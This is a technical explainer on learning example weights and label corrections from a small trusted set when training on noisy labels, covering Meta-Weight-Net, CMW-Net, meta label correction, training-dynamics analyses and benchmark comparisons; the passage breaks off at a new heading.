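Yang and colleagues ran a more demanding test on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from a reward for correct answers. For half of the problems, they replaced the reward with a coin flip. In each round, they compared the gradient for every candidate problem with the average gradient on a small trusted set of competition problems, then trained only on the best-aligned quarter.

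Corrupted problems made up 17.8% of the first selection, compared with an expected 50% under random selection. With the common rule of selecting problems the model solves about half the time, 81.8% of the selected problems were corrupted, because coin-flip rewards make a problem appear to be solved about half the time. After 100 steps, the model trained on problems selected for gradient alignment scored 44.4% on held-out competitions, compared with 37.2% for random selection and 15.2% for the common rule.

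Yang and colleagues also tested a method without a trusted set, which compares training gradients only with one another. It reached 39.1%, so most of the gain over random selection depended on the clean data. However, the separation weakened during training, and by step 100 the corrupted share of the selected problems had risen to 29.9%.

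## Learning a function that assigns the weights

The method of Ren and colleagues discards its example weights after every step, along with any information from the batch about which labels are good or bad. Meta-Weight-Net, proposed by Shu and colleagues in 2019, keeps that information in a second, very small network trained alongside the main model. This *weighting network* takes an example's current loss and outputs its weight.

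The weighting network takes an example's loss as its only input and has a hidden layer of 100 units and one output, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. With roughly 300 parameters, it can approximate almost any continuous curve. It can therefore learn either of the traditional rules, which lower the weight as the loss rises to handle noisy labels or raise it to handle rare classes, and nobody has to choose between them beforehand.

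### Three updates in each step

Write $\psi$ for the parameters of the weighting network and $V_\psi(\ell)$ for the weight it gives to an example with loss $\ell$. At step $t$ the program draws $n$ noisy examples, whose current losses are $\ell_i=f_i(\theta_t)$, and $m$ clean ones. It then makes three updates:

1. The lookahead step moves a copy of the model along the weighted gradient: $\hat\theta(\psi)=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i}V_\psi(\ell_i)\,\nabla f_i(\theta_t)$.
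2. The weighting network moves so as to lower the clean loss of that copy: $\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t-\beta\,\nabla_\psi\frac1m\sum_j f^v_j(\hat\theta(\psi))$, with its own step size $\beta$.
3. The program discards the copy and updates the real model with the new weights: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i V_{\psi_{t+1}}(\ell_i)\,\nabla f_i(\theta_t)$.

The third update treats the weights as constants, because otherwise training could lower the weighted loss just by moving examples' losses to values that receive small weights.

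The gradient in the second update is the *hypergradient*. The clean loss depends on $\psi$ only through the weights, and its derivative with respect to each weight has the same form as for free weights, $-\frac{\alpha}{n}\bar g^{v\top}g_i$. By the chain rule, the second update becomes

$$\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\frac{\partial V_\psi(\ell_i)}{\partial\psi},\qquad a_i=\bar g^{v}(\hat\theta)^{\top}g_i.$$

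Here $a_i$ is again the gradient alignment, but the lookahead step uses the current weights instead of zeros, so the program computes the clean gradient at the trial parameters $\hat\theta$.

Ren and colleagues turn the alignment directly into a weight. Meta-Weight-Net instead uses it to adjust a curve that maps an example's loss to its weight. Positive alignment raises the curve at that example's loss, and negative alignment lowers it. The published code also divides the weights in each batch by their sum, a step that isn't in the derivation.

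### What a shared curve adds

Because $\psi$ carries over from one step to the next, each weight reflects many earlier batches as well as the current one. The weights are also steadier. Shu and colleagues measured how much the weights of ten mislabelled CIFAR-10 images changed between epochs. With Meta-Weight-Net, the changes shrank until the weights settled, whereas the free weights of Ren and colleagues kept fluctuating.

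A function with one input and one output is also easy to plot. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, the learned weight rose with the loss. With 40% uniform label flips, the weight fell as the loss rose, and almost all the large weights went to correctly labelled images. The method therefore learned both traditional rules without anyone specifying whether the data was imbalanced or mislabelled.

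Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken from the sellers' descriptions. On this dataset, the learned weight first rose with the loss and then fell, unlike in the two traditional approaches, which only raise or only lower the weight as the loss grows. Shu and colleagues interpret the rise as emphasis on hard but informative photographs and the fall as protection against wrong labels. With 7,000 clean images, accuracy reached 73.72%, compared with 68.94% for plain training and 73.47% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

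Each step takes about as much computation as with free weights. The design of the weighting network hardly matters, as six versions with one to three hidden layers all scored between 88.8% and 89.6% on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label flips.

### The 2019 results and a later rerun

For the main tests on label noise, Shu and colleagues used 1,000 clean images and averaged results over five runs. They trained a wide 28-layer network under uniform flips and a 32-layer network when labels flipped to two fixed classes. The strongest competitor was gold loss correction (GLC), a 2018 method by Hendrycks and colleagues. It uses the clean set to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, and adjusts the loss for those error rates. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

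| Data and noise | Plain training | Free weights (Ren and colleagues) | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.07 | 86.92 | 88.28 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.12 | 82.24 | 83.49 | 84.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% two-class | 70.77 | 85.66 | 88.92 | 87.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.11 | 60.79 | 61.31 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.92 | 48.15 | 50.81 | 58.75 |
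| CIFAR-100, 40% two-class | 43.01 | 50.98 | 62.22 | 58.64 |

Meta-Weight-Net beat free weights in every row, with the widest margins on CIFAR-100. When all labels were correct, it lowered accuracy by about one point on each dataset, less than free weights did.

These rankings have not held up well. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reran the methods with a 32-layer network, 1,000 clean images and no data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with uniform flips, free weights beat Meta-Weight-Net at every noise rate. At 40% noise, for example, they won by 78.0% to 71.6%. But Meta-Weight-Net stayed ahead in most of the CIFAR-100 tests.

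GLC beat Meta-Weight-Net in all fourteen settings and took less than a fifth of the training time. The artificial noise suits GLC because the chance of each error depends only on the true class, as GLC assumes. Still, anyone who expects errors of that kind has little reason to learn a weighting curve instead of using GLC.

### Equal losses, opposite alignments

The weighting network's only input is an example's loss, so it would give about the same weight to the correctly labelled ambulance and the van mislabelled "ambulance", which both have a loss of about 3.0. If their alignments were 0.4 and −0.5, the method of Ren and colleagues would give the ambulance a positive weight and the van zero.

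The two photographs have equal losses, so in Meta-Weight-Net $\partial V_\psi(\ell_i)/\partial\psi$ is the same for both. Together they contribute $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ times that derivative, and both weights fall slightly. The clean set provides the information needed to separate the two photographs, but a function of the loss alone must give them equal weights.

In general, the curve moves up at a given loss if the alignments of the examples near that loss have a positive sum. This method works well when most examples with high losses are mislabelled, and badly when correct and incorrect labels produce similar losses.

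The same research group documented such a failure three years later. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *CMW-Net*, tested asymmetric noise, in which labels flip only to similar classes. The losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled images nearly overlapped, and with 40% of labels flipped Meta-Weight-Net learned a rising curve, the opposite of what noisy labels call for. At higher rates its accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed:

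| Asymmetric noise | Plain training | Free weights | Meta-Weight-Net | CMW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77.85 | 89.76 | 90.17 | 92.70 |
| 60% | 69.69 | 88.22 | 68.55 | 91.28 |
| 80% | 55.20 | 85.17 | 58.29 | 87.50 |

At 60% noise, Meta-Weight-Net did slightly worse than plain training, while free weights, which can separate examples with equal losses, did almost 20 points better. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise rate, however, Meta-Weight-Net beat free weights by five points.

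These experiments used no trusted labels. Shu, Yuan and colleagues used the ten training images with the lowest losses in each class instead of a clean set, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2019.

### Adding the class to the input

CMW-Net (Class-aware Meta-Weight-Net) sorts the classes into three groups and learns a curve for each group, because a separate curve for every class would need a lot of computation and would overfit the rare classes. Before training, k-means clustering groups the classes by how many images carry each label. The weighting network has three outputs, one per group, that share a hidden layer, and an example's class determines which output becomes its weight. With a single group, the method reduces to Meta-Weight-Net.

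Under asymmetric noise, the number of images in a class helps indicate the quality of its labels, because the flips change the class sizes. If many trucks are mislabelled "automobile", the automobile class grows and gains errors, while the truck class shrinks and stays mostly correct. CMW-Net learned to give less weight to high-loss images in the large classes and to emphasise moderately hard ones in the others.

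Class size doesn't help when it is unrelated to label quality. Under uniform flips, the three curves were nearly identical, and at 40% noise CMW-Net beat Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points. The gain was even smaller on ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals with about 8% of labels wrong. CMW-Net reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Meta-Weight-Net and 79.4% for plain training.

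Class information would not separate the two ambulance photographs either, because both are labeled "ambulance" and so belong to the same group and get the same weight. Separating them requires inputs that describe the individual example. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling*, Heck, Geishauser and colleagues (2024) use statistics of the example's losses and predicted probabilities over repeated passes through the model. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) test features that locate the example relative to the training and clean data.

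### Changing the label instead of the weight

A clean set can also teach a network to replace labels, as in the method of Lin and colleagues. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) presents an earlier version, which keeps the bilevel structure but replaces the weighting network with a correction network. This network takes the recorded label and the main model's internal representation of the image, and outputs a soft label, a probability for every class, on which the main model then trains. As before, the correction network's parameters move in the direction that lowers the clean loss after a lookahead. Zheng and colleagues look five steps ahead instead of one, which helped only when more than 60% of the labels were corrupted.

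Weighting and correction produce different error signals at the model's last layer. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ the vector with a one at the recorded label and zeros elsewhere, $w$ the example's weight and $q$ the soft label. Weighting produces the signal $w(p-e_y)$, and correction produces $p-q$. The best possible weight for the mislabelled van is zero, so the model learns nothing from the photograph. With a correct soft label, the model can learn from it as a picture of a van. But if the correction network predicts "bus", the model trains on a new wrong label at full weight.

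The advantage of correction grows with the noise rate. If every cat were labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", a correction network could recover all the labels, while a weighting network could only discard the images. This affects the main comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which averages over two kinds of noise and ten noise levels spread across the range from 0 to 100%. On CIFAR-10, their method averaged 86.81%, GLC 86.62% and Meta-Weight-Net 65.12%. On classifying Yahoo Answers questions by topic, the averages were 73.72%, 68.03% and 60.18%.

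Two features of the experiments also favour correction. Zheng and colleagues add half of each clean batch to the training data, so their main model learns directly from clean examples, which Meta-Weight-Net does not allow. On Clothing1M, they report 75.78% for their method and 73.72% for Meta-Weight-Net. The Meta-Weight-Net figure matches the one Shu and colleagues published for 7,000 clean images, but Zheng and colleagues list 50,000 for their own experiments. Some of the two-point gain may therefore come from the larger clean set.

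The rerun by Nguyen and Ta shows both sides of the trade. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data and noise | Meta-Weight-Net | Meta label correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 71.55 | 86.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 84.75 | 87.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 45.17 | 25.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 45.41 | 57.46 |

Correction won clearly on CIFAR-10 but lost by 20 points on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform flips, probably because it added label errors. With a hundred classes and uniform flips, a wrong label provides almost no information about the right one, and there are only ten clean images per class to learn from. Correction won again under flip noise, where labels tend to move to a specific wrong class and the recorded label therefore helps identify the right one. The 20-point deficit conflicts with the CIFAR-100 averages of Zheng and colleagues, which favour correction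 by almost 14 points. Nguyen and Ta froze the network that supplies the image representation, which may have weakened the corrections.

The choice also depends on what is wrong with an example. A malformed example should get a weight of zero. A mislabeled preference pair can be corrected by swapping the responses, because it has only two possible labels. Weighting networks also exist for such pairs, for example in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026).

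Weighting and correction can be combined. Shu, Yuan and colleagues extended CMW-Net so that an example with weight $w_i$ contributes

$$w_i\,f_i+(1-w_i)\,f_i^{\text{pred}},$$

where $f_i^{\text{pred}}$ is the loss against a label that the model itself predicted, averaged over earlier stages of training. A low weight now shifts trust from the recorded label to the predicted one instead of discarding the image. The alignment in the update becomes a difference: the weight tends to rise if training on the recorded label agrees better with the clean gradient than training on the predicted label does.

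This version reached 84.7% accuracy on ANIMAL-10N, nearly four points above CMW-Net alone. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label flips, it reached 95.3%, compared with 86.9% for CMW-Net alone. On both datasets, reusing the suspicious images helped far more than giving each group of classes its own curve. However, averaging predictions over time is a strong technique by itself and may account for part of the gain.

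## How the weights change during training and why they can collapse

The gradient alignment determines how an example's weight changes at a single step, but the alignments themselves change as the model learns over thousands of steps. Two recent analyses follow the weights over a whole run, and each identifies a way they can fail. Zhang and colleagues find that wrong labels lose all their weight early in training but can regain some of it later. Du and colleagues find that a few examples end up with most of the weight while other useful examples lose theirs. An older result casts doubt on whether weights make any difference once training has run long enough.

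### Why the weights might make no difference

A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit every label. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that such a model often ends up in the same place whatever the weights are. ("ERM" stands for empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training with equal weights.)

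The argument is simplest for a linear model, which predicts $\theta^\top x$ for input $x$. The squared loss on example $i$ has the gradient $(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i$, so every update adds a multiple of each input $x_i$ to the parameters, and the weights change these multiples. But if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of multiples fits all the labels, so training reaches that combination under any weights that bring the training loss to zero.

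Small weights only delay memorisation. When the inputs are orthogonal, the model still fits a wrong label with weight 0.01, but a hundred times more slowly than one with weight 1.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. The difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. A penalty for moving far from the starting parameters helps only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting its training data. They studied distribution shift, where the test data have a different mix of cases from the training data, but the argument applies equally to wrong labels.

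The result holds when training continues without early stopping and each example's weight settles at a value strictly above zero. Zhang and colleagues base their reply on the second condition. An example with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the updates, so it does not push the model to fit its label. The objection therefore fails if meta-reweighting brings the weights of mislabeled examples to zero and keeps them there.

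### Three phases of training

Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of the method in which each example has its own weight, as in the algorithm of Ren and colleagues, but the weight carries over from one step to the next. Each weight starts at 0.5, and the program clips it to between 0 and 1 after each update.

The analysis covers two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and squared loss. Let $u_i$ be the residual on training example $i$, meaning the network's output minus the recorded label, and let $u^v_j$ be the residual on clean example $j$. Let $K(x,x')$ be the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. The weights then follow, approximately,

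$$w_i\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(w_i+\beta\,u_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}K(x_i,x^v_j)\,u^v_j\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the product of the step sizes for the model and the weights. The gradient of the squared loss is the residual times the gradient of the output, so the term after $\beta$ is just $m$ times the gradient alignment.

The main assumptions are:

- The network is fully connected and so wide that $K$ barely changes during training.
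- Its last layer starts at zero, so at first it outputs zero for every input.
- The model's step size is small, while $\beta$ stays fixed.
- The similarities separate the classes: for some $\gamma>0$, $K$ is above $\gamma$ for two inputs of the same true class and below $-\gamma$ for two inputs of different classes.

In the early phase, the weights of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples move apart. Since all outputs start at zero, each residual is minus the label. If a training example is labeled correctly, the clean examples of its class have the same label and a positive similarity, and the others have the opposite label and a negative similarity, so every clean example pushes its weight up. If the label is wrong, every clean example pushes the weight down. With 1,000 clean examples, $\beta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the first steps each move every weight by at least 0.1. After about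 five steps, correctly labeled examples have a weight of 1 and mislabeled examples have a weight of 0.

In the filtering phase, the model trains only on correctly labelled examples. Its predictions for the mislabelled examples move towards their true labels and away from the recorded labels. The residuals on these examples grow, their alignments stay negative, and their weights stay at zero. Meanwhile, the residuals on the clean set shrink.

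That shrinkage eventually ends the filtering, because the clean residuals multiply every term of the update. The formula above omits small errors from the network's finite width and the lookahead step. Once the clean residuals are about as small as these errors, the direction of the update no longer depends reliably on whether the label is right.

In this post-filtering phase, the theorem no longer rules out that wrong labels regain weight, but it does not prove that they do. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero late in training.

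The theorem therefore resolves Zhai and colleagues' objection for only part of a training run. Their result applies to the end of very long training. If the weights on wrong labels settle above zero in the post-filtering phase, that result applies again and the model slowly memorises those labels.

The assumption about similarities is also strong. Ambulances and vans look alike, so a network may well respond to them similarly. Zhang and colleagues show that the similarities can all be off by the same constant if the residuals on the clean set average close to zero, because the constant then cancels out of the sum. They checked this weaker condition on the two classes of digits, an easy case. The condition still fails if some ambulances resemble vans more than they resemble other ambulances.

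### When to stop

The theorem ties the end of reliable filtering to the loss on the clean set, which a developer can measure. Once that loss levels off near zero, further updates add little information about the labels, so this is a reasonable point to stop training, or at least to stop updating the weights.

Normalisation makes this problem harder to notice in Ren and colleagues' algorithm. Dividing by the sum scales the weights back up to a total of one, however small the alignments have become, so the weights look as large as before even if they now mostly reflect error.

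Zhang and colleagues report Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy at both its best epoch and its last, which shows how much accuracy it can lose late in training. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Meta-Weight-Net and the feature-based method described below both use 2,000 clean images.

| Data and noise | Plain training | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based method |
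|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net scored 4.5 to 11.7 points lower at the last epoch than at its best epoch, and on CIFAR-10 it finished below plain training. A developer would need more trusted labels to find the best epoch, so in practice the result would probably fall between the two scores.

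These losses may have another cause besides a vanishing signal. Meta-Weight-Net's weights come from a sigmoid, which never outputs zero, so every wrong label keeps some influence throughout training. The method is therefore closer to the case Zhai and colleagues describe than to the one in the three-phase theorem.

### A cheaper method based on features

The update formula depends on how similar a training example is to the clean examples and on whether their labels agree. Zhang and colleagues use this to replace the lookahead step with a direct comparison of images. For each training image, their method goes through these steps:

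1. Take the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and subtract the average features of the clean set.
2. Compute the dot product of the result with the centred features of every clean image.
3. Find the class with the second-highest average similarity, and subtract that average from all the similarities. Only the closest class then has a positive average.
4. Count similarities to clean images with the same label as positive. Count the others as negative, multiplied by $1/(C-1)$ when there are $C$ classes.
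5. Add everything up, add a small multiple of the total to the image's weight, and clip the weight to between 0 and 1.

The published pseudocode subtracts the total in the last step, which would raise the weights of mislabelled images. This looks like a mistake, because the derivation shows that the total should be added.

If the clean set has the same number of images in each class, the third step cancels out, and the total is proportional to the image's average similarity to the clean images that share its recorded label. A van mislabelled "ambulance" could then still gain weight, because it resembles ambulances more than it resembles the average clean image. Zhang and colleagues recommend gradually changing the factors in the fourth step during training. Lowering the factor for the other classes restores the effect of the third step, so that an image gains weight only if its label matches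 the closest class.

The method takes little compute because it needs no gradient through a lookahead step. It mainly adds one matrix multiplication per batch. A variant that uses the gradients of the network's output instead of its features takes more compute but was no better overall, and its accuracy was within a point of the feature-based version's in every setting.

The table shows that its accuracy is good. It beat Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch by one to two points on CIFAR-10 and by six to twenty on CIFAR-100. The strongest other competitor in most settings was FINE, a 2021 method that filters out suspicious examples. The new method beat FINE by about a point in two of the three CIFAR-10 tests and matched it in the third. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric flips, the new method scored 73.2% and FINE scored 61.7%.

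Most of the competitors, including FINE, don't use a clean set, so part of the method's advantage may come from the 2,000 trusted labels. Its margins were also smaller with natural errors than in the best case with artificial errors. On Clothing1M, it reached 74.16%, compared with 73.27% for the best competitor. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, it led by one to four points.

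### Why weights with a shared total concentrate

In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, each weight has its own limit of 1, and any number of examples can reach it. Du and colleagues study weights that compete for a fixed total, because the training loss divides by their sum $S=\sum_k w_k$. Raising one weight then lowers every other example's share $p_k=w_k/S$, which changes the update. With $a_i$ for the gradient alignment of example $i$ and $c$ for the product of the step sizes, it becomes

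$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{c}{S}\,(a_i-\bar a),\qquad \bar a=\sum_k p_k a_k.$$

An example now gains weight only if its alignment exceeds the weighted average $\bar a$, so an example with positive alignment, which would lower the clean loss, may not gain weight.

Suppose three helpful examples have alignments of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. At equal weights, the average alignment is 0.667, and the example with alignment 0.8 gains weight because it is above the average. If the weights later shift to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the weighted average rises to 0.89, and the same example loses weight even though it is as helpful as before.

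| Alignment | Equal shares: $a_i-\bar a$ | Later share | Later: $a_i-\bar a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.333 | 0.60 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.133 | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.467 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Every shift of weight towards the best-aligned example raises the average alignment that other examples must exceed to gain weight. Du and colleagues prove that if the alignments stay constant and one is larger than all the others, that example's share of the weight tends to 1 and the other shares tend to 0. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) reports the same concentration in data selection for language models and includes a simulation in which one weight first rises and then falls.

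The optimisation is working correctly when this happens. One lookahead step lowers the clean loss by roughly the step size times $\bar a$. If the shares must add up to one, $\bar a$ is largest when the best-aligned example has all the weight. Concentrating the weight therefore solves the one-step problem, but it is wrong for a model that has to learn from thousands of varied examples.

The raw weights also shrink. In the second half of the example, the three changes add up to −0.67 before scaling, so $S$ falls. The update divides by $S$, so the changes then become larger.

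Given the same three alignments, Zhang and colleagues' version of the method would raise all three weights to 1, because it lowers a weight only when the alignment is negative. Ren and colleagues' version would assign weights of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, then compute new ones from scratch at the next step. Weights therefore become extremely concentrated only if they both carry over between steps and share a fixed total.

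The effect is weaker in real training, partly because the favoured example's gradient shrinks and its alignment falls as the model fits it. A weighting network also tends to give similar examples similar weights, so it cannot easily single one out. Even so, Du and colleagues found that a single example held between 5% and 25% of the total weight in batches of 64 or 256, where equal weighting would have given it 1.6% or 0.4%.

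### Noisy updates and larger batches

The *effective batch size* expresses this concentration as a number of examples:

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective batch size is one divided by the sum of the squares of the examples' shares of the total weight. It equals the actual batch size when all shares are equal, and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For the shares 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, it is about 2.1. If one example in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective batch size is 14.

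A small effective batch size makes the updates to the weighting network erratic. When one example dominates the batch, the hypergradient depends heavily on which example that happens to be, and another random batch might push the network in another direction. Du and colleagues measure this with the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*. If $\Delta$ is the hypergradient from a random batch, the ratio is

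$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{\|\mathbb E[\Delta]\|^2}{\mathbb E\big[\|\Delta-\mathbb E[\Delta]\|^2\big]}.$$

The ratio is the squared length of the average update divided by the variance around that average. When the ratio is 0.01, a typical update deviates from the average by ten times the average's length. In the experiments, the weighting network's ratio was about a tenth of that of the image classifier it guided.

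The suggested remedy is a larger batch. Du and colleagues' measurements show that the ratio rises as the batch grows. They also derive an upper bound on the ratio that loosens with batch size, though this alone does not prove that the ratio will rise.

They also give the weighting network inputs besides the loss. These include an image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training and clean sets, its distance from the centre of its class in each set, how often a separately trained classifier learned and then forgot it, and whether it is real or synthetic.

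The table shows how batch size and features affect accuracy (in percent, averaged over four image benchmarks). The last row gives results for a simpler method, which trains a classifier on the clean set and then discards the training images that this classifier scores poorly.

| Method | Batch size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 68.26 |
| Meta-Weight-Net, loss only | 64 | 68.84 |
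| All features | 64 | 70.96 |
| All features | 256 | 72.68 |
| All features | 1,024 | 73.75 |
| Loss only | 1,024 | 69.85 |
| Raw image | 1,024 | 68.20 |
| Classifier's internal features | 1,024 | 71.77 |
| Filtering with a classifier trained on clean images | – | 70.86 |

Du and colleagues report a gain of 5.49 points over training without selection, compared with 0.62 for Meta-Weight-Net (0.58 when calculated from the rounded averages in the table). The gain required both the larger batch and the better features. The learned weights barely beat the simple filter when the method used all features but a batch of only 64, and they did worse than the filter when it used a batch of 1,024 but only the loss as input.

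Meta-Weight-Net's single input is a likely cause of its weak result. Weight concentration does not explain the result, because the version in this comparison did not normalise its weights. Larger batches need more memory, but a batch of 256 fitted on one workstation graphics card and kept most of the gain.

None of these tests involved flipped labels. Du and colleagues trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images that were distributed differently from the test images, such as photographs when the test images were sketches. A bad training example here has the wrong style or an artefact from the image generator. Many such examples still help a little, and in that case it matters that the update compares them with one another. A flipped label more often has a negative alignment and should lose weight under either rule. Larger batches should make the updates steadier with flipped labels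 too, but they may not produce the same five-point gain.

### Short-horizon bias

The weights concentrate partly because examples are judged by their effect on a single step. This is an instance of a more general problem, *short-horizon bias*, which arises when the best choice for the next step differs from the best choice for the whole run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) described it for learning rates, the step sizes of ordinary training.

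One study used a simple loss with 1,000 parameters that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Random noise in the gradients makes the parameters bounce around in the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces this movement and immediately lowers the loss, but it also slows progress in the shallow directions, where most of the later improvement has to come from. A schedule that used the best learning rate for each next step ended at a loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimised over all 250 steps.

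The bias requires both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. Without noise, the greedy schedule did as well as the other. Optimising the schedule over more steps was of limited help. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits for 20,000 steps, a schedule optimised for the first 100 steps led to a final training loss more than a thousand times as high as the loss from a schedule optimised for the full run.

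Halving every example weight in an unnormalised loss has the same effect on a simple gradient step as halving the learning rate. A one-step lookahead could therefore lower all the weights only because smaller steps make training more stable. Normalising the weights prevents this, but the method's comparisons between examples remain biased.

*Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this remaining bias with a model that has one parameter, $\theta$. Two sources of training data have the losses $\theta^2/2$ and $(\theta-1)^2/2$, and the clean loss is also $\theta^2/2$. The first source matches the clean data perfectly, so it should get all the weight. Suppose training starts at $\theta=-10$. The clean gradient is −10, and the gradients of the two sources are −10 and −11, so their alignments are 100 and 110. The second source gains weight because its gradient is slightly larger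 in magnitude and, at this point, has the correct sign.

The second source starts to do harm only after $\theta$ has passed zero, and by then it may have nearly all the weight. Das and colleagues prove that if training starts far enough away, a one-step lookahead drives the weight of the matching source to zero. A longer lookahead avoids this because the model has time to approach the point each mixture leads to.

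With a fixed budget of $N$ model updates, however, a longer lookahead leaves fewer updates for the weights. Das and colleagues show that the best lookahead length grows in proportion to $\log N$ with exact gradients and to $\sqrt{N\log N}$ with gradients from random batches. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

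They also trained a small convolutional network on three sources of handwritten digits: ordinary images, rotated images and images with wrong labels. The clean set consisted of rotated images. Short horizons gave the rotated source too little weight, which led to a high clean loss. Moderate horizons did best, and very long ones did worse because the weights changed too rarely.

These weights apply to whole sources of data. There is less evidence for single mislabelled examples, and the longer lookahead of Zheng and colleagues helped only at high noise rates. A wrong label usually harms the model both immediately and later, so short-horizon bias probably matters more for choosing among correctly labelled examples than for finding mislabelled ones. For instance, a correctly labelled photograph of an ambulance may help little until the model has learned what vehicles look like.

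## What the clean set must contain, and when to train on it directly

Every weight in the methods described so far depends on the average gradient of the clean set, so an error in that gradient affects all the weights. The methods assume that the clean labels are correct and that the clean examples resemble the cases the model will face, cover every class or type of prompt, and are numerous enough to give a stable average. A clean set that meets these conditions is also good training data, and for some tasks training on it directly works better than using it to compute weights.

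### Correct labels

One wrong label in a very small clean set can reverse the weighting. In the worked example above, the clean set was the single point $(1,+1)$, with gradient −0.5. Flipping its label changes the gradient to 0.5 and reverses the sign of every alignment, so the mislabelled training point gets all the weight and the three correctly labelled points get none.

In a larger clean set, random errors partly cancel. Take binary logistic regression with parameters $\theta$ and a clean example $x$ with true label $y=\pm1$. At $\theta=0$ the gradient of the loss is $-yx/2$, so flipping the label reverses it. If a random share $r$ of the clean labels is wrong, the expected gradient is

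$$(1-r)\Big(-\frac{yx}{2}\Big)+r\,\Big(\frac{yx}{2}\Big)=(1-2r)\Big(-\frac{yx}{2}\Big).$$

Random errors therefore shorten the expected gradient but keep its direction, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. An error rate of 20% leaves 60% of the gradient's length, and a rate of 40% leaves 20%. At 50% the expected gradient is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

Normalising the weights makes up for the average gradient's lost length but not its lost reliability, because individual gradients vary as much as before. An equally reliable average needs at least $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many clean examples, which is about 2.8 times at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

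The simple scaling holds only at the start of training. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of $q$, the expected gradient is $-(q-r)\,yx$, which changes sign once $q$ falls below $r$. If 20% of the clean labels are wrong, the clean-set loss then penalises the model for giving the correct label a probability above 80%.

Systematic errors change the direction of the gradient from the start. Suppose half the clean examples are $x=(1,0)$ and half are $x=(0,1)$, all with the true label $+1$. Correct labels give an average gradient of $(-0.25,-0.25)$, and 30% random errors shorten it to $(-0.1,-0.1)$. If the same number of errors all fall in the second group, 60% of that group's labels are wrong and the gradient becomes $(-0.25,+0.05)$. Training examples like those in the second group then get a positive weight only if their labels are wrong.

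If the people who check preference pairs share a taste for long answers, the weights will favour training pairs with the same bias.

Anyone who controls the clean set can deliberately steer the weights this way by changing very few labels. Ren and colleagues used 5,000 training images and ten clean ones to train a network to tell fours from nines. Making most of the clean labels wrong would take six changes, compared with more than 2,500 for the training set.

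### Guiding sets with wrong labels

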